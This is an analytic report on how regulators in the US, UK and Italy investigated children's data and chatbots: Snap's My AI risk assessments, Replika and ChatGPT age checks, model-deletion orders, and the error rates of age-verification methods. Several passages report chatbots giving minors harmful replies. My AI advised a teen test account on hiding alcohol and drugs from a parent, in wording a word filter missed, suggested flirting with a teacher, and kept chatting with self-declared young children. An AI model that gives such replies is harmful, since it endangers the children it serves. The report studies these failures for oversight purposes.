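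The FTC still listed the case as pending in November 2025. No settlement or ruling appears to have been reported since, and no public account of the defendants' answer is readily available, so all of these claims remain untested allegations. The government has asked for a jury trial, where Rice could present his side.

NGL and Sendit drew their fake messages from fixed lists, so investigators could read every message the apps might send and count how often each one went out. This made the government's work easier than it would be with a chatbot, because no company can list everything its chatbot might tell a child.

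### Deleting data and the models built on it

Once the government has shown that a company misused children's data, it usually orders the company to delete the data. That leaves open what happens to software already trained on it. The government took opposite approaches to such software in two settlements a year apart.

Kurbo was a weight-management app for children and teenagers, owned by WW, formerly Weight Watchers. The FTC alleged that Kurbo collected children's personal information without proper parental consent, and that it knew their ages because thousands of users had indicated that they were under 13, according to the law firm ZwillGen. In 2022 WW and Kurbo agreed to pay $1.5 million. They had 30 days to get parents' consent to keep the children's information or delete it, according to another law firm, Wilson Sonsini.

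They also had to destroy any "models or algorithms developed in whole or in part" with the information, according to *FTC Takes Action Against Company for Collecting Children's Personal Information* (2022). The order called this material "affected work product", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *FTC COPPA Settlement Requires Deletion of Children's Personal Information* (2022). The FTC had already used the remedy against the data firm Cambridge Analytica in 2019 and against Everalbum, a photo app that trained facial recognition on its users' pictures, in 2021. Student Privacy Compass' *FTC Requires Algorithmic Disgorgement as a COPPA Remedy for First Time* identifies Kurbo as the first COPPA case to include it.

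Deleting a child's data does not remove its effect on a model already trained on it. Training adjusts the numbers inside the model slightly in response to each example, and deleting the example does not reverse those adjustments. Nobody can identify the numbers that came from one child's data. The dependable remedy is to destroy the model and train a new one without that data, which can be very expensive. Under the Kurbo wording, even a small amount of children's data in a large training set would be enough to require the model's destruction.

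Checking that a company has complied is difficult. An inspector would first need a list of every model the company had trained, with the training dates and data for each. The inspector would then have to look for copies in backups and on engineers' machines, and for newer models the company had built from the old ones. A digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from a file's contents, can show whether the model in use is identical to the one the company promised to destroy. But a few minutes of extra training would change the fingerprint, and the inspector would then have to rely on the company's training logs, if it had kept any.

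Testing the model from outside gives even weaker evidence. Models tend to be slightly more confident about examples they were trained on, so an investigator with a child's original records could feed them in and check whether the model is unusually confident about them. The test is unreliable for a single record, and the order to delete the model also requires the company to delete the records. An auditor would probably have to take a sealed sample before the deletion, which would mean keeping some children's data to prove that the deletion had happened.

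The public doesn't know whether Kurbo had a model to destroy. A legal commentary published by JD Supra noted that nothing indicated which algorithms, if any, the term covered.

In the Alexa case, the Department of Justice's *Stipulated Order for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalty Judgment, and Other Relief* (2023) forbids Amazon from using information to create or improve models after processing the deletion of that information, but lets the company keep using existing models and anything else it built before then. When the FTC announced the settlement, an official said that COPPA did not allow companies to keep children's data forever, "and certainly not to train their algorithms", but the order let Amazon keep any improvements that Alexa's speech recognition had gained from the children's recordings.

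Officials can check the Alexa order more easily, because it mostly concerns individual requests. Amazon must delete the data of a child's profile that has been inactive for 18 months, unless the parent asks to keep it, and must delete a child's information whenever a parent requests it. It must keep records of those requests and its responses. Every year for ten years, a vice president must certify that the company is complying. The government may pose as a customer and may also demand documents. An official could therefore set up a child's profile, record a few voice requests, delete them, and ask Amazon for everything it still held on that account, including the transcripts. The order also requires a 20-year privacy program with annual tests of its safeguards, but the program covers only location data from the Alexa app, not children's voices.

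Neither approach would transfer easily to the maker of a homework app that rents its language model from a larger company. The app maker could destroy a model it had trained itself. But if the supplier had also trained its general model on the children's messages, an order against the app maker would not ordinarily require the supplier to destroy that model, which millions of other people use. To get that result, the FTC would probably have to bring a case against the supplier.

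### What the files leave out

These investigations are slow. The FTC sued Sendit's owner about 26 months after notifying it, and the Alexa case took longer. A chatbot could change many times in that period, and unless the company had kept the old versions, investigators could no longer examine the product described in its records.

The published evidence is also selective, because government lawyers choose which messages to quote, and a joke in a group chat can look worse in a complaint than it did in context. The NGL messages are still damning, because several of them discuss plans that the company then carried out. Other companies have probably noticed, and their lawyers may well advise staff to put less in writing.

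The main limit of company records is that they contain only what someone chose to record. The government could trace Amazon's deletion failures by date because Amazon had looked for them. A company that has never measured how often its chatbot gives children harmful replies has no such record, and it has some reason not to start measuring, since the figure might appear in a complaint. Stored conversations, like those in the lawsuits over Character.AI, could fill part of the gap, but only if the company has kept them and someone goes through them. The FTC can also demand written answers, such as how many dangerous replies a chatbot's filter missed last month, but a company that had never counted could truthfully answer that it doesn't know.

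## Reading the company's own risk assessment: Snap's My AI

Even if a company has never counted its chatbot's dangerous replies, it may have had to write about the risk of them in a DPIA, which the ICO can order it to hand over. The ICO ordered Snap to do so in 2023, shortly after the American company, which runs the messaging app Snapchat, released a chatbot called My AI. *Decision of the Information Commissioner* (2024) describes the investigation in about 60 pages and is probably the fullest public account of a regulator examining a chatbot that teenagers use.

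### From launch to decision

Snap began to consider a generative AI feature in January 2023. It released My AI to subscribers to Snapchat+, the paid version of the app, on February 27 and to all UK users on April 19. Snapchat had 21 million monthly users in the UK that May, according to the ICO's *UK Information Commissioner issues preliminary enforcement notice against Snap* (2023). My AI sits at the top of a user's list of chats and answers using a language model that OpenAI runs.

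Snap sometimes releases features to subscribers first to see how its keenest users respond. Many of My AI's first users were children. From March 1 to April 18, 13- to 17-year-olds made up about 35.5 percent of My AI's daily users. According to figures Snap supplied a year later, they made up only about 14.5 percent of Snapchat's daily users in the UK.

In March Snap had asked for a meeting with the ICO and put My AI on the draft agenda, but the meeting took place on April 20, the day after the full launch. The ICO then asked Snap informally to answer eight general questions about generative AI and, in May, to share its DPIA. Snap declined to share the DPIA, which it called a "live document" that it was still updating, and preferred to answer the questions first. On May 19 the ICO sent a legally binding information notice demanding every version of the DPIA.

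Snap sent the latest version of its risk assessment on May 26 and three older ones on May 31, with parts blacked out. It explained that it had removed links to confidential internal resources, and that a submission to another regulator had recently caused a security problem of this kind. The ICO insisted on full copies and received them on June 5. The links led to documents that, Snap later explained, contained its detailed privacy and risk assessments. On June 23, the ICO told Snap that it was under investigation and demanded some of those documents.

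It mattered that the ICO asked for every version of the DPIA. Snap had dated the first February 24, three days before the subscriber launch, and the second April 13, six days before the full launch. The third was dated the day of the ICO's notice, and the fourth the day of Snap's reply. If the ICO had asked only for the current version, it would have received one that Snap finished after getting the notice.

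In a provisional enforcement notice on October 6, the ICO proposed to order Snap to stop using UK users' data for My AI until Snap produced a new DPIA and the ICO confirmed that it met the legal requirements. Snap sent written objections on November 3 and a fifth DPIA on November 22, argued its case at a hearing on December 14, and answered further questions in February. On May 21, 2024, nearly 15 months after the first launch, the ICO closed the case without enforcement.

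### What a DPIA must contain and how the ICO judges it

The four parts of a DPIA under Article 35 are the description of the processing, the judgement of whether it is necessary and proportionate, the assessment of risks to people's rights and freedoms, and the safeguards. The ICO reads "rights and freedoms" as covering human rights in general, not only privacy, so the risks to assess include harmful replies from a chatbot.

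The ICO's guidance, which is not legally binding, breaks these duties into practical questions. How does the company collect, share and store the data, and for how long? How many people does this affect, and how sensitive is the information? Could the company reasonably achieve the same result in another way? For each risk, the company should estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and explain how far each safeguard reduces the risk.

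The legal standard for the answers in a risk assessment is fairly forgiving. In a 2019 case about police use of facial recognition, the High Court held that an organisation must "exercise reasonable judgment based on reasonable enquiry and consideration". It fails if it starts from a demonstrably false premise or carries out the assessment in a clearly inadequate way. Under that test, the ICO asks whether a company looked into a question sensibly and does not have to decide whether its answer was right.

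Even so, in its provisional notice the ICO found fault with all four parts of Snap's early DPIAs. Snap had not properly explained how it used messages to choose advertisements, or how long it kept each kind of data. It had compared My AI to a search engine without considering whether people might reveal more to a chatbot. It had not assessed the risks of showing advertisements to teenagers or of handling sensitive data on a large scale. Snap had written that every risk would be "compounded" for 13- to 17-year-olds, yet the two versions it completed before the launches contained no extra safeguards for them.

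Another fault was that the DPIA did not match the app. The first three versions of the DPIA listed, as a safeguard, a pop-up telling users not to share confidential or sensitive information with My AI. Snap then moved that instruction to a support page, without giving a reason, and did not put it back in the pop-up until December. Anyone using the app could have seen what the pop-up said, but they would have needed the DPIA to know that Snap was relying on the missing instruction.

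### A risk that Snap recorded as "high" and "accepted"

All four early versions contained a row about users aged 13 to 17. Snap rated the likelihood of harm to them as "probable", the severity as "significant" and the overall risk as "high". In the next table, which covered the risk remaining after its safeguards, Snap still rated the risk "high" and marked it "accepted".

Taken literally, this meant that Snap had launched a chatbot knowing it posed a high risk to children, and had broken Article 36 by not consulting the ICO first.

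Snap said the entry was a mistake. In a signed witness statement, a senior executive said that Snap had decided, at meetings held from February 22 to 24, 2023, that its safeguards had brought the risk to children down to "medium". By its account, someone recorded this wrongly in the first DPIA, and the mistake passed into the next three versions without the team noticing.

The ICO accepted Snap's explanation and found that Snap had not broken Article 36. But it noted some inconsistency in what Snap had told it during the investigation, and pointed out that Snap had described its process as "careful, thorough and rigorous" while repeating such an important error four times.

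The explanation is believable. People copy old tables into new documents, and a company that meant to hide a high risk is unlikely to have written it down four times. But the evidence for it is thin. The witness worked for Snap and made the statement after the ICO had threatened to shut the chatbot down in the UK. The ICO's decision cites no minutes or emails from February 2023 that give the rating as "medium". The legal outcome depended on that rating, since a remaining risk of "medium" does not trigger the duty to consult.

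Snap's account also makes DPIAs harder to rely on as evidence. If it is true, Snap's DPIA misstated the company's view of the risk to children for nine months, and Snap corrected it only after the ICO asked. That error made Snap look worse, but one that understated the risk would have been much harder to spot, because a risk marked "medium" would have given the ICO no reason to ask.

### The fifth DPIA

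In the early versions Snap had assessed risk in tables of single words such as "probable" and "high", with no reasons. The ICO called this assessment cursory. The fifth DPIA identified seven risks:

- My AI might give biased, inappropriate, harmful or misleading replies.
- Users might tell it sensitive things about themselves, such as details of their health or sexuality.
- Someone might get into the stored conversations without permission.
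- Teenagers might overshare, or lean on My AI for emotional support and become isolated.
- Users who don't pay, and so can't remove My AI from the top of their chats, might think it was using their data even if they never wrote to it.
- Even a rough location, combined with the content of messages, might help to identify a user and expose them to physical danger.
- Users might reveal information about other people.

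For each risk, Snap scored the likelihood and severity, listed its safeguards, scored the remaining risk, and explained why it had rejected alternative safeguards. It then considered the position of 13- to 17-year-olds under each of the 15 standards in the Children's Code. The ICO's decision reports the scores for four risks, one from the general list and three from the part on teenagers.

| Risk | Likelihood | Severity | Overall | After safeguards |
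|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenagers see unsuitable content, including advertisements | Probable | Significant | High | Medium |
| Teenagers don't understand how My AI uses their data | Probable | Significant | High | Low |
| Profiling and targeted advertisements harm vulnerable teenagers | Remote | Significant | Medium | Low |
| Users share sensitive data | Probable | Significant | Medium | Medium |

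The scores are not fully consistent, since "probable" and "significant" give "high" in the first two rows but "medium" in the last. Snap may have meant that users would probably share sensitive data, not that harm would probably follow, but the ICO did not comment on the difference. The last column matters most legally, and it depends on Snap's own estimate of how well its safeguards work.

The fifth DPIA was much better than the first four, and the ICO credited Snap with considerable time and effort. But Snap wrote it seven months after the full launch, with the regulator's criticisms in hand. The law firm DAC Beachcroft said the provisional notice had given Snap "a clear checklist" of what was missing. The fifth DPIA therefore shows that Snap could answer those criticisms, but it can't show that anyone thought the risks through before teenagers started using the product, as Article 35 requires.

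The ICO decided that Snap complied "as of 22 November 2023" but never made a final finding on whether the earlier versions had broken the law. The order it had proposed would only have required Snap to stop until it had a proper DPIA, and by then Snap had one. In the press release that closed the case, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO told the industry to deal with such risks before bringing products to market. Snap paid no penalty for the months in which, in the ICO's provisional view, it had not dealt with them.

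### The safeguards on record

The investigation produced a detailed description of how My AI works, which nobody could get by recording the app's traffic. When a user writes to My AI, Snap sends OpenAI the message along with earlier messages, stored notes about the user that Snap calls "Memories", the user's city if they share their location with the app, and Snap's standing instructions. If the message suggests that the user might buy something, Snap also shares it with Microsoft, which supplies an advertisement to put in the reply. Microsoft is not allowed to use the data to build profiles of users.

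Snap also tells OpenAI's model whether the user is under 18. Snap uses the lower of the age the user gave and the age it has inferred, so a 14-year-old who claims to be 25 still counts as a child if Snap's inference is right. The model is instructed to give younger users age-appropriate answers on subjects such as alcohol. All children are in one bracket, so a 13-year-old and a 17-year-old appear to get the same treatment.

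Snap checks each reply against a list of terms before the user sees it, and sends an error message instead if it finds a match. Certain terms in the user's message bring up vetted information and self-help resources. Software scans the pictures that users send. The ICO blacked out the listed terms and the subjects that trigger the self-help replies, which is sensible, since publishing them would help people get round the safeguards.

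Parents can see in Snap's Family Centre whether their teenager is using My AI, and since early 2024 they can switch it off. My AI refuses to write school essays.

These safeguards have different weaknesses. The age bracket works only if the model follows the instruction, which models don't always do. A word list is more predictable but catches only the words on it. The Utah Division of Consumer Protection's *Complaint and Jury Demand* (2025) recounts a March 2023 test in which *The Washington Post* got My AI to advise a 15-year-old test account on hiding alcohol and drugs from a parent. Such advice can be written entirely in ordinary words about mints and laundry, which a word list can miss.

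Knowing how much the safeguards help requires measuring them, for example by counting how many harmful replies the word list stopped in a month and how many got past it. The ICO's decision gives no such figure for any safeguard, though Snap may have had them. The ICO accepted the move from "high" to "medium" because Snap had explained its reasoning, and Article 35 does not expressly require a company to prove that reasoning with tests.

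### What the ICO did not decide

The ICO repeatedly noted in the decision that it was not endorsing Snap's conclusions. It made no finding on whether Snap had a lawful basis for using the data or kept it for too long. It also did not assess My AI's compliance with data protection law beyond Articles 35 and 36.

Snap claimed in its fifth DPIA that people would, if anything, be "more tentative" with My AI than with a search engine, which is hard to believe. In the same document, Snap acknowledged that a chatbot designed as an "AI best friend" might lead users to share sensitive information, and that teenagers might overshare. The ICO had evidence that users were sharing sensitive information, but it declined to decide whether Snap was right and counted the passage as proof that Snap had considered the question.

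Some of that evidence came from a company document called "Daily Log of Issues with My AI Responses", which covered April to June 2023, the chatbot's first weeks with the general public. Judging by its title, it listed replies that had gone wrong. An auditor interested in the chatbot's behaviour would probably start with this log. The ICO cited it once, in a footnote, to show that users were revealing details such as their ethnic origin and sexual orientation. The ICO did not report how many problems Snap had logged, how many involved children or what Snap did about them.

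The decision also doesn't describe the ICO testing My AI. It describes emails, information notices, letters, written arguments and a hearing. The material closest to the chatbot itself is two pictures of the pop-up notice, from September and December 2023, in an annex. ICO staff may have tried My AI on their own phones, but the published reasoning uses nothing they saw. This follows from the case the ICO chose to bring, because a conversation with the chatbot would not have shown whether Snap had written an adequate DPIA.

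The ICO could have asked Snap for real conversations. Snap says it keeps text messages to My AI and its replies until the user deletes them or closes the account, and that it logs employees' access to them. A sample of conversations with 13- to 17-year-olds would have shown what the safeguards let through. But it might have missed the conversations that mattered most, because Snap keeps "certain sensitive topics" out of long-term storage to protect users' privacy.

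The product also changed during the investigation. Snap added voice notes between the fourth DPIA in May and the fifth in November, and a child's voice is a new kind of data. The published decision does not identify which version of OpenAI's model was answering users at either launch or when the fifth DPIA passed. The ICO's approval therefore applies to a document, and would not lapse if Snap or OpenAI replaced the model the following week.

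### The FTC's unpublished complaint

In the United States, the FTC focused on harm to users. On January 16, 2025, it announced that it had referred a complaint to the Justice Department about My AI and the "allegedly resulting risks and harms to young users". The investigation began as a check on whether Snap was obeying a 2014 privacy settlement and widened to other possible violations, according to the FTC's *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025). Bloomberg Law's *FTC Refers Snap Case Over AI Chatbot to Justice Department* (2025) reports that the FTC must refer a case to the Justice Department when it seeks civil penalties or when a company has broken a settlement.

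The FTC doesn't usually announce referrals, but it thought that announcing this one was in the public interest. It did not publish the complaint or describe the harm. Snap replied that My AI had "rigorous safety and privacy processes" and that the FTC "lacks concrete evidence", according to Reuters' *US FTC refers complaint about Snapchat use of AI chatbot* (2025). Outsiders can't judge Snap's claims without seeing the complaint.

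Three commissioners voted to issue the statement, and the FTC recorded the other two, Melissa Holyoak and Andrew Ferguson, as absent. Ferguson published his objections the same day in the *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson In the Matter of Snap, Inc* (2025). He called the closed meeting "farcical" and argued that the complaint rested on a misreading of Section 5 of the FTC Act and conflicted with the First Amendment. He could not give detailed reasons because the complaint was secret, but he promised a fuller statement if the Justice Department filed it.

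The Justice Department never filed the complaint. Ferguson became the FTC's chairman four days after the referral, when the administration changed. In August 2025 Snap was still warning investors about the matter, as Swift reported in *Snap warns of continued regulatory risk from US 'My AI' chatbot probe* (2025). According to Snap's *2025 Annual Report*, which came out in early 2026, the Justice Department let the legal deadline pass, which returned the complaint to the FTC. The FTC had taken no further action, and Snap had no indication that it would. The FTC's case page, *United States of America, Plaintiff, v. Snap, Inc., a corporation, Defendant*, lists only the two statements from January 2025.

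The referral is very weak evidence about My AI. It shows that a majority of the commissioners, after seeing whatever the staff had collected, found "reason to believe" that Snap was breaking the law or about to. The case's lack of progress is no stronger as evidence in Snap's favour, since the new chairman had opposed it on legal grounds before he took over. If FTC staff tested the chatbot or read children's chats, the results remain in the agency's files.

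### Utah's investigators try the chatbot

Utah sued Snap on June 30, 2025, with a different kind of evidence from the ICO's. The state had subpoenaed Snap's records, and its investigators had opened accounts posing as teenagers and talked to My AI. Most of the quotations are blacked out in the public version of the complaint. No court has ruled on the allegations.

The ICO's paperwork is useful for the parts of the complaint that concern data. Utah argues that Snap misled users because its privacy policy said it did not share "private communications" with service providers, while their conversations with My AI went to OpenAI. West Virginia made a similar claim in November 2026, adding that Snap sends conversation content to Microsoft, according to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat My AI Chatbot* (2026). Snap had already described both transfers to the ICO, which had published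 the description. The states therefore hardly need to prove that the sharing happened, but they will have to argue over whether a teenager's chat with software counts as a private communication.

According to the complaint, My AI gave a 15-year-old's test account suggestions for flirting with an adult teacher. It also kept chatting after a user claimed to be 12, and then 8, although Snapchat's minimum age is 13. The complaint doesn't date most of the tests, but it presents the failures as continuing in 2025. More than a year earlier, Snap had told the ICO that My AI knew which users were under 18 and adjusted its answers.

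In one of these exchanges My AI told the user "I don't have your age on file", but the age bracket may still have been working. Snap passes on only whether the user is under 18, so My AI could have had the bracket and still been correct that it didn't have an age. Chatbots are also unreliable about what information they hold. To find out, an investigator would need the text that Snap sent to OpenAI along with that message.

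## Disputes over age checks

The text that Snap sent to OpenAI would show which age bracket Snap had put a user in, but not whether the bracket was right. Any measurement of how a chatbot treats children depends on the brackets being right. If an auditor asks a company for 1,000 conversations with minors, the company can only draw them from accounts it has labelled as minors'. The sample would miss a 12-year-old who gave 1990 as her birth year. She may well have lied to avoid the restrictions on children, so the sample would leave out some of the children most likely to have received adult replies. If the company records no ages at all, it can't draw the sample.

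Regulators can't easily correct the labels themselves, so they have mostly asked whether the company seriously tried to find out who was a child. Italy asked this about two chatbots, and Britain asked it about Reddit and Imgur.

### Replika

Replika is a companion app made by Luka, a company in San Francisco. Each user creates a virtual character, which can be a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. On February 2, 2023, after press reports and preliminary checks, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered Luka to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Luka responded by blocking the app there.

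The Garante's final decision, *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), describes how easily a child could use the Replika chatbot. Users registered with a name, an email address and a gender. Replika did not ask their age or block users who told the chatbot that they were underage. The Garante also found that some replies were clearly unsuitable for children and that the app could produce sexually explicit material.

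Luka argued that it did not offer Replika to minors, noting that the app carried a 17+ rating in Apple's store, the highest Apple allowed. During 2023 it also told the Garante about new safeguards. Every sign-up page would ask for a date of birth, and a child the app turned away would have to wait 24 hours before trying another date. Software would look for signs in conversations that a user was under 18. In June 2023 the Garante agreed to suspend the block if Luka put such measures in place. When the Garante later brought formal charges, Luka filed no defence.

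The Garante fined Luka 5 million euros in April 2025, according to *AI*, a press release it published that May. Because Luka said Replika was for adults, the Garante dropped the charge that the company had no valid consent for children's data, reasoning that a company needs no legal basis for processing that is not supposed to happen. But the same claim hurt Luka on another charge, because European law also requires companies to collect no more data than they need. A service for adults did not need children's data, and Luka had collected it by not checking users' ages.

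The Garante's staff also tested the age gate that Luka had built since the block, and found three weaknesses:

- A user could change the date of birth in the profile after signing up, with no further check. A child could register with a false date, enter the real one later and keep using the app.
- The 24-hour wait did not work in a browser's private mode. A child could try again at once with a different email address, even an invented one.
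- The software that looked for minors reacted only when a user stated outright that they were under 18. It then asked the user to confirm that they were over 18.

Anyone with a browser could repeat these tests, so they are strong evidence that the age gate was weak, but they can't show how many children got through it. The first weakness is also odd because Luka's own database could have contained a birth date showing that a current user was a child.

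Luka has appealed against the decision.

### ChatGPT in Italy

The Garante blocked ChatGPT on March 30, 2023, ten days after a data breach. It suspended the ban on April 11 on condition that OpenAI made changes, and the service returned at the end of the month. The new age check still relied on self-declaration, with users in Italy confirming that they were 18, or at least 13 with a parent's permission.

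In November 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI 15 million euros. The missing age check was one of five violations it listed. The others concerned the data breach, the legal basis for training, the privacy policy and a publicity campaign that OpenAI had not run as ordered. The authority warned of "exposing children under 13 to inappropriate responses", according to Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024). OpenAI called the fine disproportionate and said it was nearly 20 times the company's revenue in Italy during the period.

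OpenAI challenged the fine in court on ten grounds, including that the Garante had misapplied the rules it used on age checks. The Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled the whole decision on March 18, 2026, without ruling on that ground, because the wrong regulator had made it. Ireland's data protection authority had recognised OpenAI's Irish subsidiary as its EU base on February 15, 2024, about three weeks after the Garante opened formal proceedings. The judge held that the case belonged to the Irish authority from that date. The Garante had argued that it could still punish violations that had already ended by then, and it had sent Ireland only the ones it considered ongoing. The judge found no legal basis for that distinction.

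The ruling leaves open whether ChatGPT should have had an age check in early 2023. It also lets companies delay such cases by opening an EU office during an investigation, which can move the investigation to another country. Luka told the Garante in 2023 that its only EU establishment was in the Netherlands, so it could make a similar argument in its appeal.

### Imgur and Reddit

The British cases concern an image-sharing site and a discussion forum, but they show in more detail what a regulator expects a company to know about its users' ages.

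MediaLab, the Californian owner of Imgur, told the ICO that it did not know how many children used the site. Its terms allowed under-13s to use Imgur with parental supervision, but MediaLab collected no birth dates and had no way to check whether a parent was supervising. It relied on reports from other users to find underage accounts. When the ICO asked how many it had removed in the past 12 months, MediaLab answered "None", according to the ICO's *Penalty Notice to MediaLab.AI, Inc* (2026).

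The ICO therefore made its own estimate from public sources, mainly surveys of children's media use by Ofcom, the communications regulator. It concluded that between about 46,000 and 96,000 children under 13 had used Imgur in the UK from 2021 to 2023, along with 24,000 to 101,000 aged 13 to 17. These figures are rough, but they were enough to show that many children used the site. ICO staff also browsed Imgur in 2025 and found potentially harmful content whether the "mature content" setting was on or off.

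MediaLab said it relied on consent to use under-13s' data, but it had no way to get parents' consent. It had been considering age checks but dropped the idea in August 2025, citing the cost and its plan to leave the UK, which it did that September. MediaLab accepted the ICO's provisional findings, and the ICO fined it £247,590, less than the £393,000 first proposed.

Reddit fought harder against the ICO, which fined it £14.47 million in February 2026. The ICO's *Reddit issued with £14.47m fine for children's privacy failures* (2026) reports that Reddit had no measures to check users' ages until July 2025, although its terms banned under-13s. Reddit also had not carried out a DPIA on the risks to children before January 2025, although it allowed 13- to 17-year-olds to join.

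Reddit argued that under-13s made up only about 1 percent of its users and that it had not designed the site to appeal to children. Reed Smith's *UK ramps up underage user restrictions and enforcement* reports that the ICO replied that 1 percent was still a substantial number of children. Reddit's ban on under-13s also weakened its legal position. Addleshaw Goddard's *An analysis of the ICO's Reddit decision and Ofcom's comparable powers* explains that Reddit could not rely on a contract with them because it had never offered them one. It could not rely on consent without a parent's authorisation, and the ICO saw no legitimate interest in using the data of people whom Reddit's terms banned.

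The ICO and the Garante drew opposite conclusions from a similar fact. In Italy, Luka needed no legal basis for children's data because its service was not for children. In Britain, Reddit broke the law because it used under-13s' data without one. The British reading seems better to me as a matter of incentives, 

because a company can't escape it just by writing an age limit into its terms, though the Italian one still left Luka with a fine.

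Reddit's main public defence was privacy. MKFM's *Reddit fined more than £14m over children's privacy failures* quotes the company as saying it "doesn't require users to share information about their identities, regardless of age", and Figueiredo (2026), in *Reddit to appeal UK fine of £14.5m*, reports its argument that the ICO's approach would make it collect more private information. Reddit appealed but later withdrew, which the ICO announced on December 4, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office investigation into Reddit over use of children's data*. Reddit told Smalley (2026), in *Reddit agrees to nearly $19 million fine*, that it still disagreed with the decision. The fine is final, but no tribunal has tested the ICO's reasoning.

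Since July 2025 Reddit has asked users in the UK for a selfie or a photo of an ID before they can see mature content. To open an account, they still only have to declare their age. The ICO told Reddit that relying on declared ages was risky because the check is easy to get round, and it is keeping the company under review.

### How the methods work and how often they fail

With self-declaration, users enter a birth date or tick a box. It costs almost nothing and collects little data, but it works only if children tell the truth. Privacy regulators tried nearly 900 websites and apps in 2025 and got past the age checks on 72 percent of them, most often where the check was self-declaration, according to Addleshaw Goddard.

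Behavioural prediction estimates age from how someone uses an account. The company trains a model on accounts whose owners' ages it knows, uses it to score other accounts, and chooses the score above which it treats a user as a minor. OpenAI began rolling this out on ChatGPT in January 2026. Its signals include how long the account has existed, the times of day the user is active, usage over time and the age the user gave. Accounts that look underage get a more restricted chatbot, and OpenAI said it would choose the restricted version when it was unsure. An adult misclassified as a minor can send a selfie to Persona, an identity-checking company that Reddit also uses. OpenAI published no error rate with the launch.

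Other large chatbot makers combine the methods differently. Google estimates ages from account activity, such as searches and videos watched, and lets adults correct a mistake with an ID or a selfie. Anthropic requires users of its Claude app to be 18 and closes accounts that it confirms belong to minors, relying partly on what users say in conversation. Character.AI adopted age checks when it barred minors from open-ended chats in late 2025.

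Age prediction is weak on new accounts because they have no history. It is also hard for outsiders to test, because an account that an adult runs for an afternoon doesn't behave like one that a 13-year-old has used for three months.

Face estimation is easier to test. The software estimates an age from a selfie, usually after checking that a live person is in front of the camera. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) tested six such programs on about 11.5 million government photos in *Face Analysis Technology Evaluation* (2024). The best program's average error on visa photos was 3.1 years, down from 4.3 in a 2014 test. Errors were almost always larger for women's faces than for men's. NIST keeps testing new programs, so the best ones have probably improved since.

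An average error of 3.1 years causes many mistakes near a cut-off. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on the true age, their standard deviation is about 3.9 years. A program that admits anyone who looks at least 18 would then let in about 30 percent of 16-year-olds and turn away about 30 percent of 20-year-olds. Admitting only people who look at least 25 would let in about 1 percent of 16-year-olds, but it would turn away more than three-quarters of 22-year-olds, who would then need another way to prove their age. These figures illustrate the trade-off and don't predict how any one product performs, because errors for teenagers may be smaller than the average over all ages.

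Australia ran an official trial of age checks before it barred under-16s from holding social media accounts. In tests on school students, age estimates based on their faces were within 18 months of their true age in 85 percent of cases, the Australian Broadcasting Corporation reported in June 2025. The other 15 percent were off by more than 18 months, a large error when the question is whether someone is 15 or 16.

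Document checks, which compare a photo of an ID with a selfie, are the most precise method for people who have an ID and use their own. A child can borrow a parent's or older sibling's ID, though the selfie match should catch many of those attempts. Many 13-year-olds have no photo ID, so document checks are better at proving that someone is an adult than that someone is a child. Some adults have no photo ID either.

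### A million accounts

The share of minors among a chatbot's users affects how well each of these methods works. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 accounts and 100,000 of them belong to minors. Its age check catches 90 percent of the minors and wrongly flags 5 percent of the adults.

| | Flagged as minors | Treated as adults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minors | 90,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
| Adults | 45,000 | 855,000 | 900,000 |
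| Total | 135,000 | 865,000 | 1,000,000 |

A third of the flagged accounts belong to adults, even though the method wrongly flags only one adult in 20, because there are nine times as many adults as minors. If only 20,000 of all the accounts belonged to minors, the same method would flag 67,000 accounts, and 49,000 of them (73 percent) would belong to adults.

The 45,000 adults wrongly flagged as minors will notice that the chatbot has started to refuse things, and many will complain or send a selfie, but the 10,000 minors who were missed have no reason to tell anyone. A company that judged its method by complaints would see only the wrongly flagged adults and would be tempted to flag fewer people.

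The second check can also clear minors whom the first check correctly flagged. If all 90,000 flagged minors sent selfies and the face check passed 10 percent of them as adults, another 9,000 would get the adult version, and the company would miss 19,000 minors instead of 10,000.

If an auditor sampled the 135,000 flagged accounts, one-third of the conversations would come from adults and none would come from the 10,000 missed minors. Estimating the miss rate requires running the method on people whose ages are already known. This is fairly simple for a face check. An auditor could recruit 1,000 minors, with their parents' consent, and have them try to pass as adults. If the check stopped 900 of them, it would probably stop between 88 and 92 percent of children like those recruited. To test behavioural prediction, the volunteers would have to use the chatbot normally for weeks, and the auditor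 would have to see the scores it gave them.

### Checking age means collecting more data

Every age check stronger than self-declaration needs more information about all users, including adults. Face estimation needs a picture, a document check needs a name and an ID number, and prediction needs a record of behaviour, which for a chatbot may include what people have confided to it. This information can be stolen. In October 2025, the chat platform Discord disclosed that hackers might have obtained images of about 70,000 users' government IDs from an outside supplier. Users had sent many of those images to appeal decisions about their age.

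Reddit's objection therefore has some force, and the principle of collecting no more data than necessary can support either side. The Garante used it to argue that Luka should have checked ages, while Reddit argued that checking would mean collecting too much. An outside firm can reduce the conflict by doing the check, passing on only a yes or no, and deleting the picture at once. A service can also avoid the check by giving every user the full protections of the Children's Code, but this doesn't work for a service that bans under-13s, because it has to keep them out.

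American law also complicated age checks because COPPA treats a child's photo as personal information. A general-audience company that asked for selfies to find out which users were under 13 could break the law by collecting a ten-year-old's selfie without a parent's consent, before it knew that consent was required.

The FTC held a workshop on January 28, 2026, on age verification tools and how they fit with COPPA. In a policy statement on February 25, the agency said it would not bring COPPA cases against general-audience and mixed-audience services (those aimed partly at children) for collecting personal information without parental consent if they used it only to determine a user's age. To qualify, a company must delete the information promptly, keep it secure, tell parents and children about the collection, and share it only with firms that can protect it. It must also take reasonable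 steps to choose a method likely to be reasonably accurate. The FTC said it would also review the COPPA Rule on this point.

The statement deals with the selfie problem, but it is only a promise about how the FTC will use its discretion. It doesn't change the Rule, so it doesn't bind state attorneys general. It also sets no figure for "reasonably accurate". Deleting pictures promptly has the same drawback as deleting voice recordings promptly, which makes tests on volunteers more important.

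### The reward for not looking

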